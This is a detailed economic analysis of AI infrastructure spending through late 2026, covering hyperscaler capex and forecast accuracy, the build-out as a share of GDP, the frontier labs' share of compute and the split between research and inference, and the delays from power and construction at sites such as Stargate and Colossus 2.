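The 2025 row comes from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. The 2024 figures, and each company's 2023 figure except Amazon's, are calculated from the growth rates in that post. The 2023 total comes from a later post, Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*, and Amazon's 2023 figure is that total minus the other companies' figures. The 2026 figures come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*, which collected them from the companies' October earnings reports.

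Spending grew 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025, and it will grow 73% to 78% in 2026 if the companies meet their guidance. Quarterly spending rose from about $133 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $172 billion in the second and $210 billion in the third. The third-quarter total was 84% higher than a year earlier.

Reports disagree about which year Microsoft's $170 billion capital spending figure covers. According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that it was for calendar 2026. An article on the Taiwanese news site udn, *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, assigns it in one place to fiscal 2027, which ends in June 2027, and in another to calendar 2027.

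Microsoft's $170 billion figure fits its other numbers only if it covers calendar 2026. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion from July to September and expected to spend more than $50 billion from October to December. If the figure were for fiscal 2027, less than $75 billion would remain for the first half of 2027, or under $38 billion a quarter, yet Hood expected spending to grow faster in those months. If it were for calendar 2027, Microsoft would be planning a cut from its current rate of about $200 billion a year. Microsoft lowered the figure from $175 billion in October because some outside suppliers had delivered computing capacity late.

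Amazon's guidance of $220 billion is probably lower than the year's total will be under Fitzgerald's method, because Amazon's number is for cash spending and his quarterly figures include finance leases. Subtracting the other three companies' spending from the four-company total suggests that Amazon had spent about $177 billion by the end of September on his measure. The guidance would then leave only $43 billion for the last quarter, a little over half of what Amazon spent in the third. The four companies could therefore spend more than $740 billion for the year.

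The companies have given few figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects a significant increase. udn reports that Alphabet will spend more than $300 billion, but in the statement it quotes, the company's chief financial officer gives no figure and promises details with the next results. Going from about $200 billion to $300 billion would be a 50% increase. If all four companies raised their budgets by that much, they would spend about $1.1 trillion.

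Other estimates for 2027 are close to that. Fitzgerald thinks a collective trillion dollars is likely. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows analysts expecting about $1.1 trillion, and LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion. The companies gave their outlook before technology shares fell in November, when the Nasdaq lost $1.3 trillion of market value, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*. They can still change their plans, but Alphabet has limited room to do so because, at the end of September, it had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, including computing capacity and energy.

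### Forecasts against outcomes

The usual measure of what markets expect companies to spend is the consensus, the average of investment analysts' published forecasts. It is hard to tell how far off the consensus was in 2023 and 2024, because series such as Vanguard's replace old forecasts with actual spending once a year is over. Recent forecasts have been both too low and too high. In February, Amazon announced plans to spend $200 billion in 2026, well above Wall Street estimates (Angelo, 2026). In the third quarter, however, Microsoft spent 11% less than analysts expected and Alphabet 7% less.

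The companies' own budgets were also too low. AI 2027 lists their announced budgets for 2025 as $100 billion at Amazon, $80 billion at Microsoft, $75 billion at Alphabet and $65 billion at Meta, a total of $320 billion. They spent $416 billion, or 30% more. Some of the gap may be a difference in definitions, since Microsoft's budget may not have included the $29 billion of finance leases counted in its spending. Without those leases, the four companies still spent 21% more than they had budgeted.

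In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner guessed that worldwide investment in AI would roughly double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast that spending on AI data centers would be $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027.

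Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment will total about $1 trillion worldwide in 2026. Both forecasters expected the world to reach that level in 2027, so by this measure spending is a year ahead of their forecasts. Narrower measures give much lower totals. The market research firm IDC (2026) projects $487 billion in AI infrastructure spending in 2026, which would make Aschenbrenner's forecast almost exactly right. For 2025, S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) reports revenue of $337 billion for a market that includes chips, storage, networking and security tools.

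| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' budgets for 2025, announced by April 2025 | $320 billion | $416 billion | 30% too low |
| Companies' guidance for 2026, given in early 2026 | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion (October guidance) | up to 16% too low |
| Aschenbrenner, AI investment in 2024 | $150 billion | $270 billion (AI 2027's estimate) | 80% too low |
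| Aschenbrenner, AI investment in 2026 | $500 billion | $1 trillion (Goldman Sachs) | 100% too low |
| AI 2027, data-center spending in 2025 | $400 billion | $337 billion (S&P Global, narrower) | 19% too high |
| AI 2027, data-center spending in 2026 | $600 billion | $1 trillion (Goldman Sachs) | 67% too low |

Each forecast error here is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, as a percentage of whichever is smaller.

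Goldman's figure is more comparable to these forecasts than IDC's, because Aschenbrenner included sites, buildings, cooling and power, which he thought made up close to half of data-center spending. But Goldman's measure could be broader than his, so company accounts provide a useful check. If all $155 billion that the four companies spent in 2023 was ordinary spending, and they have kept ordinary spending at that level since, then $565 billion to $585 billion of their 2026 guidance is for AI. That is at least 13% more than Aschenbrenner expected from the whole world, without counting Oracle, the neoclouds, xAI or any Chinese company. Total AI spending probably exceeds his forecast by much more than 13%, though possibly by less than 100%.

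AI 2027 did better on the years up to 2025. Its figures for 2023 through 2025 total $780 billion. Goldman puts cumulative AI investment since 2022 at $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, with about $800 billion of it before 2026. So AI 2027 had the level of spending about right when it was written, but missed the size of the next jump.

Aschenbrenner's forecast of $2 trillion for 2028 is still within reach. Investment would have to grow 41% a year from Goldman's $1 trillion, which is slower than the recent pace. But in Vanguard's series, analysts on average expect hyperscaler spending to be almost flat, at between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030. If they are right, spending will nearly stop growing after 2027, about three years before the date Todd uses in his version of the temporary-boost argument, and Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion for 2030 will be far too high.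 However, forecasts for distant years tend to be cautious, and analysts did not predict Amazon's increase even a few weeks ahead.

### What the company totals hide

Sources disagree even on what the companies spent in 2025. Fitzgerald puts the total for the four at $416 billion, while Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of $359 billion for the same companies. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, gives $380 billion for the five largest US technology firms.

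Published totals differ partly because companies define capital expenditure differently when they talk to investors. Epoch AI found that Microsoft includes new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for, Meta includes repayments on its finance leases, and Alphabet and Oracle report only cash payments. Growth rates depend heavily on the base. The $650 billion that Axios reported as guidance for 2026 was an increase of 81% over Bloomberg's $359 billion, but 56% over Fitzgerald's $416 billion. Epoch AI avoids the problem by applying one definition to the companies' regulatory filings. It estimates that spending by the four companies plus Oracle grew 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%.

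When a hyperscaler rents chips from a neocloud, the type of lease determines whose total includes them. Under an operating lease (an ordinary rental), the spending appears only in the neocloud's capital expenditure. Under a finance lease, it may appear in both companies' figures, so adding CoreWeave's spending to Microsoft's risks counting the same machines twice. Microsoft's totals do include some capacity leased this way, since late deliveries by outside suppliers reduced its third-quarter figure.

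Companies can also keep whole data centers out of their capital expenditure totals. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will rent the sites once they are ready. Other investors will therefore put up about $33 billion, none of which will appear in Meta's capital expenditure. Epoch AI notes that its own series understates how much the companies invest in capacity because it leaves out operating leases.

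Some of Amazon's capital spending goes to warehouses and trucks for its retail business and to a satellite network, rather than to data centers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, accounted for $96.5 billion of the $134.7 billion that Amazon spent in 2025. The other $38 billion was 9% of the four-company total, and Fitzgerald calls attributing it to data centers the most common mistake in reading Amazon's figures. Spending outside AWS has grown since. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS spent $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion, leaving $27.6 billion for everything else. Fitzgerald also puts AWS's share at over 73%, which doesn't match these dollar figures and would leave closer to $20 billion.

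Even data-center spending is not all for AI. Alphabet's infrastructure also runs Search, YouTube and ordinary cloud services, and the company doesn't publish how much goes to each. AI 2027 cites estimates by the research firm Omdia of what each company spent on AI servers in 2024. These total about $100 billion for the four companies, or 40% of their 2024 capital expenditure. The other 60% includes buildings and power equipment that AI servers need, so 40% is a lower limit on the share that went to AI.

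If prices are higher than forecast, spending can exceed a forecast without buying more compute than expected. AI 2027 forecast that the cost of owning one H100-equivalent would fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026, because newer chips do more work per dollar. If the cost had stayed at $25,000, the compute that AI 2027 expected to cost $600 billion in 2026 would have cost $750 billion, or 25% more.

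Some prices have gone up. Hood listed higher memory and storage costs among the reasons Microsoft's spending would grow faster in the first half of 2027. The companies don't say how much of their increases come from prices, so the gap between Goldman's $1 trillion and the earlier forecasts doesn't measure how far ahead of schedule the compute is.

Microsoft now puts about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived assets, mostly processors, up from 50% a year earlier. Its total capital spending rose by about 30% over the same period. These figures imply that quarterly spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled, from $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell from $17 billion to $11 billion. Microsoft's purchases of computing equipment therefore grew faster than its total spending. Money spent on chips also becomes usable compute sooner than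 money spent on buildings, provided there are enough finished buildings to put the chips in.

Alphabet has to replace its servers and networking equipment more often than its data centers. It says that this equipment, which took 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter, generally lasts six years, while its data centers last between seven and 40. If a company spends the same amount every year on servers that last six years, its stock of servers grows for six years, and after that each year's purchases only replace the servers it retires. If it spent the same money on buildings that last 30 years, its stock of buildings would grow for 30 years.

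### The build-out as a share of GDP

Comparing AI with past investment booms requires adjusting for the size of the economy. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) makes this adjustment starting from physical capacity in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper. He estimates that a one-gigawatt data-center campus costs about $41 billion, including computing equipment and power infrastructure. He expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later.

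The capacity completed by 2032 would cost about $7.5 trillion. Companies' spending by then on projects that finish later brings the total to $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63% of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year. That is a larger share of GDP than any earlier American infrastructure boom took. The table compares the September paper with the draft circulated in March. The September figures for past booms come from CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

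| Build-out in the United States | Average share of GDP per year, September paper | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Railroads, 1865–1890 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | a little over 1% | 1.6% |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | below 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Telecoms, 1996–2003 | a little over 1% | 0.8% |

The years for past booms come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. His figure for AI rose by almost a third in six months, and some of the historical shares also changed, so the comparison is only approximate. AI ranks first in both versions, but in March a modest change in assumptions could have erased its lead over railroads.

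The bigger uncertainty is that the AI figure is a projection, while the others describe past booms. Goldman Sachs puts actual AI investment in the United States in 2026 at just under $600 billion, or 1.8% of GDP, which is well above the telecoms boom but below the average for railroads. If 2025 was no higher than 2026, and if the two estimates count roughly the same things, spending in the remaining six years would have to average more than 4.2% of GDP, more than twice the 2026 share, to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's figure. That is hard to reconcile with forecasts that hyperscaler budgets will level off after 2027.

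The increase stands out more for its speed than its size. Another Vanguard chart lines up investment booms by the number of years since each began. AI investment had risen by about 1.1 percentage points between its third and fourth years. Railroads and postwar car manufacturing peaked at around 1.3 points near year five, and telecoms at 1.2 points a little later. AI investment also exceeded Vanguard's December 2025 forecast.

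Other countries have had larger investment booms than the US. According to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, private British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 totaled about 40% of a year's GDP, or roughly 4% a year, which is more than the share projected for AI. The Manhattan and Apollo programs each took about 0.4% of US GDP in their peak years, less than a quarter of Goldman's estimate for AI in 2026.

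GDP shares also don't reflect how long the assets last. Computing equipment accounts for two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus, and buildings and power infrastructure account for the rest. The long-lived part of the projected AI build-out therefore comes to about 1.2% of GDP a year, close to his March figure for electrification. Railroad locomotives and telecom switching equipment also wore out, but a larger share of what those booms left behind was still useful decades later.

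## How much of the money reaches frontier research

Only some of the computing capacity that this money buys goes into developing more capable models. A large part goes to users other than the frontier labs, and the labs use a good deal of theirs to serve customers. Most of the rest goes to experiments, and a small share to final training runs. Public figures exist for each of these divisions, but they come from different companies and years, and most are outside estimates.

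### The frontier labs' part of the world's compute

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, but buyers had not installed all of them. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate assumes a one-quarter delay between sale and use, which leaves about 16 million in use. A two-quarter delay leaves about 12 million. The neocloud CoreWeave said in 2025 that installation took it about three months, and later in the year only weeks, but the full delay could be longer because chip sellers may record a sale well before a cloud company takes delivery.

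Epoch AI then estimated how much of this total each of five labs used. The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company has published the electrical power of the data centers it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted power into a number of chips using the specifications of Nvidia's servers and a guess at the mix of chip generations. It got a similar answer by dividing OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16 billion by plausible rental prices. If OpenAI's power figures include cooling and other overhead, the true total could be up to about 30% below the estimate.

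Less evidence is available for the other labs. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. The rest is shared between DeepMind and products such as recommendation systems, which choose the videos and advertisements people see. Outside estimates from mid-2025 split Meta's compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendations.

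Epoch AI refined the estimates in September 2026. The last column below shows them divided by 16 million, the number of chips in operation if installation takes one quarter.

| Lab | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
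| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five together used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. If buyers took two quarters to get their chips running, the share was 51%, so Epoch AI's conclusion in May that the five probably had less than half depends on the length of that delay. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% on the first assumption and 24% with the two-quarter delay. Epoch AI estimates 15% to 20% for the pair.

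What counts as "used by a lab" is also unclear. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own cloud customers, and counting this use would add perhaps 25% to OpenAI's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that it has no definition of frontier use that would settle, for example, whether a video generator counts.

The remaining half or more serves smaller developers of language models, companies that run open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and work on image and video generation, robotics, biology and recommendations. Some of it helps frontier research indirectly. For example, Epoch AI roughly estimates that better recommendations may earn Meta tens of billions of dollars a year, which Meta can spend on its lab.

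### Research against serving customers

OpenAI put most of its compute into research in 2024. The Information and The New York Times saw documents the company had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortized over "multiple years". Because amortizing spreads a cost over several years' accounts, OpenAI must have spent more than $1 billion on that research compute in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies $2 billion. Research and training then account for $5 billion of roughly $7 billion in compute spending, or 74%.

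The guess about amortization hardly affects the share. Amortizing over three years gives 77%, and taking the $1 billion at face value gives 69%. A bigger weakness is that the documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter's figures were projections. The documents also appear to leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models for its own products.

By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute about evenly between research and inference. Half of a $16 billion cloud bill is $8 billion, so research spending grew by roughly 60% even though its share of the total fell.

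Anthropic's share moved the other way. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a sale of stock, on October 26. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), published by Tom's Hardware, divides the company's compute bill as follows.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
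| Serving paying customers | 1.02 (44%) | 2.38 (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 (5%) | 0.64 (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 (51%) | 5.93 (66%) |

Claude is Anthropic's family of models. The amount for free access is the outlet's upper estimate, which makes the last row a minimum.

Anthropic amended its prospectus on November 2 to add the third quarter. CNN Chile, in *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), gives $18.81 billion for compute and infrastructure over nine months, so the third quarter cost about $9.9 billion, more than the first half. Anthropic attributed its operating loss for the quarter mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Short-term capacity costs significantly more than the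 same capacity under a multiyear contract, so about half of the quarter's spending bought compute at a premium, and Anthropic's compute grew by less than its spending. The division between customers and research seems to have changed little, since Dagens PS, in *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), cited a Financial Times figure of about 25% for paying customers on November 18.

The category that holds the other $5.93 billion covers more than research. It includes the cost of running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, some of whom work in sales and operations. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of this use, at the list prices customers pay, overtook the monthly wage bill (excluding share awards) in April 2026 and rose more than 250-fold between January and September. But list prices greatly overstate the cost of the compute.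 Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of revenue in the first half, so if internal use costs the same to run, every $100 of it at list price took about $15 of compute.

Anthropic regards its internal use of Claude as part of model development, since Claude runs experiments, prepares training data and writes most of the company's code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate compute, and includes a snapshot of its own allocation. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of the company's research compute in the week of July 13–20, and safety work about 6%. One week is limited evidence, especially with internal use growing fast, but it suggests that most of the research compute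 in July still went to work led by people.

Anthropic's accounts also show how much it values research compute. The company manages its chips as one pool and says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. In the first half, each dollar of compute that served paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue, yet Anthropic spent two and a half times as much on compute for training, research and internal use. It was therefore giving up sales to keep researching, though the $6.80 average probably overstates how much, because additional customers might have paid less or asked for more expensive work.

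OpenAI and Anthropic may differ because they serve different kinds of users. OpenAI has around a billion users, many of whom presumably pay nothing, while Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, which often pay for each token. Because the two labs are moving in opposite directions, no single ratio can be assumed to be typical.

### The small share of final training runs

Denain and Wu estimated how much research compute went to the final training runs of released models. They used reported spending for OpenAI and, for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the accounts each company published when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

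| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The spending totals are fairly solid, but the cost of the training runs is uncertain. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in OpenAI's figure, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends give almost $1.2 billion. This one model could therefore have used anywhere from 3% to 24% of the research budget, although all three assumptions are unlikely to be off in the same direction.

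MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share falls to about 12%, but this is too low because the adjustment removes the video models' training runs while keeping the experiments behind them in the total. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its research figure covers payments for outside computing services but not the hardware it owns. The three companies' shares could all be near 10%, or MiniMax's could be twice that.

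One explanation for the small share is waste, including failed jobs, idle chips and duplicated work. If three labs hide their results from one another, each has to pay to discover that the same idea fails, and the field learns nothing new from the second and third experiments. On this view, the headline research budgets overstate how much the money accelerates AI.

The other explanation is that progress comes from experiments, and the final run only turns what researchers have learned into a product. A simple comparison shows why a lab might favor experiments. If OpenAI had stopped experimenting and put all of its research compute into final runs, those runs could have been about ten times as large. A rival that kept experimenting, and so improved its methods threefold a year, would match that advantage in effective compute after a little over two years and then pull ahead. This overstates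 the value of experiments, because it credits a lab's own experiments with all of the improvement in its methods, when labs also learn from each other.

If labs learn from each other, companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments and should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, because it spent about the same share on final runs as OpenAI did, with a research budget less than a twentieth as large. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

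The second explanation probably accounts for more of the money. Anthropic was short of compute and had paying customers waiting, so it had a strong reason to cut experiments that taught it nothing. However, no single lab can remove duplication between labs by managing its own chips better. If budgets stop growing, a lab with a lot of waste could double its final run by cutting that waste, while a lab that depends on its experiments would have to cut some of them, and its methods would then improve more slowly.

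### A dollar through all three divisions

Multiplying the shares gives a rough, illustrative estimate of how much of a dollar's worth of working AI compute reaches each stage. The labs' share of world compute is from the end of 2025, the research shares are from OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, and the final-run shares are from companies of very different sizes. The calculation also assumes that Google's and Meta's labs divide compute between research and customers as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

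| Of $100 of AI compute | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the five frontier labs | $35 | $40 | $50 |
| Share of that for research | 50% | 66% | 74% |
| Reaches frontier research | $17.50 | $26.40 | $37 |
| Share of that for final runs | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| Reaches final training runs | $1.70 | $3.20 | $8.40 |

In the middle case, about a quarter of the compute goes to frontier research, and about 3% trains the models that the labs release. The outer columns combine three low assumptions or three high ones, so the true figures are probably nearer the middle.

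Most new spending on AI compute does not go to frontier research. A trillion dollars of investment pays for only about $250 billion of it, which weakens the view that money accelerates AI. But the small share also supports that view, because it leaves room for frontier research to grow for a while without any growth in the world's supply of chips, if the labs outbid other users or serve fewer customers.

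### Whether serving customers also helps research

Serving customers does not take compute away from research if the revenue pays for more compute, as it now does at Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, the company had 66% of its revenue, about $10.7 billion, left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. This was 1.8 times what it spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Wages and other costs exceeded what was left after that compute spending, resulting in an operating loss of $693 million.

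Anthropic's compute costs fell from 251% of its sales in the first quarter of 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). In the third quarter they rose to about 58%, on revenue of $17 billion. Revenue growth also slowed to 47% over the previous quarter, after revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

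Revenue also helps a lab raise money from investors. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (Dwarkesh, 2026) argues that this is the main purpose of revenue, and that labs would rather not spend a growing share of their compute on inference. A lab that used most of its chips to serve customers would in effect be admitting that bigger models were no longer worth training. Anthropic's behavior fits this account, but OpenAI's even split in 2025 fits it less well, unless its huge user base left it little choice.

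Customers may also help by showing a lab where its models fail. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026) describes a flywheel in which usage improves models and better models attract more usage. The idea is plausible, but Morningstar presents it as one reason to expect lasting profits, and it is too optimistic about profits in at least one place. It credits Anthropic with an operating profit in both of the first two quarters of 2026, when Anthropic lost $1.7 billion in the first. Usage can also help competitors, who can train their own models on the answers they get, as Anthropic's complaint about MiniMax suggests.

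Labs may also need fewer chips than before to serve each customer. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew almost twice as fast as its general compute capacity. If that continues, labs can serve more customers with the same share of their chips and leave the rest to researchers.

### How long the labs can keep gaining share

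OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the supply of chips, which they can do only while other users hold compute for them to take. Epoch AI illustrated the limit by supposing that the two have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in five. If the frontier labs at Google, Meta and xAI are growing as fast, the room for growth runs out sooner.

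Other users would be squeezed well before that. While the two labs' share is small, everyone else's compute can also grow quickly, by about 2.75-fold in the first year of the example. After a little over four years, the labs would hold two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and everyone else's would have to shrink for the labs to go on quadrupling theirs.

Newer growth rates change these dates considerably. Li estimates that world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year, not threefold. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending grows only threefold a year. The table shows the dates for combinations of these rates, starting from 20% each time.

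| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years until the labs' share doubles | Years until other users must shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 | 9.7 |

Chips have been getting about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would make the labs' compute grow faster than their spending, but higher rental prices in 2026 worked against that. OpenAI's plans imply growth between the rates in the table's rows. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12 by the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year. With more efficient chips, its compute would grow a little over threefold a year.

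The labs can't easily take the headroom either, because other companies hold much of it under long cloud contracts, and buying them out is expensive. Google reportedly pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, roughly twice the open-market price by Dwarkesh's estimate. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Deals like these give the strongest labs more compute, but they only move it from one frontier developer to another, so the five labs' combined share is unchanged.

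Frontier labs can increase their share of the world's computing power only temporarily, but forecasts that extend their recent compute growth into the 2030s assume that they will keep doing so. In Epoch AI's example, the labs' compute growth would fall from fourfold to threefold a year once their share stopped rising. A hundredfold increase would then take 4.2 years instead of 3.3, provided that the world's stock of chips was still tripling each year.

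## The delay between money and usable compute

A lab that outbids another user for chips already in operation gets the compute almost at once. New capacity takes much longer, and the wait grows with the size of the order. A company can reserve a few hundred chips from a cloud provider within days, but one that needs a million has to put up buildings and find as much electricity as a mid-sized city uses, and its chipmaker may need a bigger factory.

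### The stages and how long they take

Most of the times in the table come from a 2025 Epoch AI article on lead times. The range for a one-gigawatt campus comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which describes its satellite tracking of large sites. The 150 days for fitting out a building is Epoch AI's default assumption when it dates those sites. The wait for turbines comes from TechCrunch, as reported in UA.News' *SoftBank lost more than $3 billion on gas turbine orders*.

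| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Rent hundreds or a few thousand chips | Hours to days |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | About six months |
| Expand an existing chip factory | About two years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | Four to five years |
| Build a data center for hundreds of thousands of chips | One to two years |
| Bring a campus to one gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction |
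| Build a large power plant | Two to three years |
| Get new gas turbines | Waiting lists run into the early 2030s |
| Connect to the grid | Often years, depending on the place |
| Fit out a building once it has a roof | About 150 days |
| Install delivered chips | Weeks to three months |

Adding up the stages in the table would overstate the delay, because many of them overlap. A developer can order chips while builders are still pouring foundations, so the slowest chain of steps determines when the computing power is available. Skipping a step can save a lot of time. xAI finished its first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, in 122 days by using an existing factory building.

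Permits can add years before construction starts. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to matter less in the current political climate. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money to build.

Epoch AI's list has no separate entry for advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside a processor. The AI 2027 forecast named these two as the main limits on chip production. Chipmakers can't ship an AI processor without both, so a shortage of either delays delivery.

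### Power is the usual obstacle in late 2026

Chip factories still limit how much compute the world can add, but their output is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Memory is a weaker point, since Microsoft has complained about its rising cost. However, reports about late projects mostly attribute the delays to the site and its electricity supply.

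Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* relays a Financial Times report based on satellite analysis by the data company SynMax. According to the report, about 40% of the American sites due in 2026 were at risk of delay, and major projects would run more than three months late. The causes included regulation, shortages of labor and materials, and a lack of available utility power. The companies denied being behind schedule.

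Parekh (2026) collects later reports in *AI*, a newsletter post. Utility regulators were refusing grid connections to projects that didn't bring their own power. The regulatory data firm RegLayer counted at least 47 large projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that authorities had blocked, in 2026. The research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned American pipeline credible. Bernstein's figure is weak evidence of delay, because speculative plans that nobody was going to build don't count as delayed. The other reports support the view that a lack of electricity and local consent holds up real projects, although scarcer credit has also slowed some.

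Politics could lengthen the delay. More than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026. Parekh writes that governors including Greg Abbott of Texas and Kathy Hochul of New York had moved to make developers cover their own costs or to pause projects. A lasting pause would matter most in Texas, which has 15 of the 99 sites listed in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, more than twice as many as any other state, and three of the seven sites in OpenAI's Stargate project.

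### Stargate and Colossus 2: plans against working capacity

OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion project. In March 2025, xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for a cluster called Colossus 2. Companies rarely report how much of such a site is running, so Epoch AI estimates it by measuring the chillers and cooling towers in satellite images, since a site can't run more chips than it can cool. It then checks the result against permits and company statements.

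These estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, though they were nearly exact in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity. They are estimates of capacity, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. Epoch AI now lists IT power, meaning power for the computing equipment alone. Across its 99 sites, total power including cooling is about 1.3 times IT power, so the table below multiplies by 1.3 wherever a source gives only IT power.

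| Date | Project | Plan at the time | Working capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Colossus 2 | Power secured for over 1 GW | 0.2 GW |
| April 2026 | Stargate, all seven sites | Over 9 GW by 2029 | 0.6 GW |
| August 2026 | Colossus 2 | 2.0 GW in early 2027 | 1.2 GW |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 2.0 GW in early 2027 | 1.6 GW |
| Late November 2026 | Stargate's Abilene site | 1.2 GW by the end of September | 1.1 GW |

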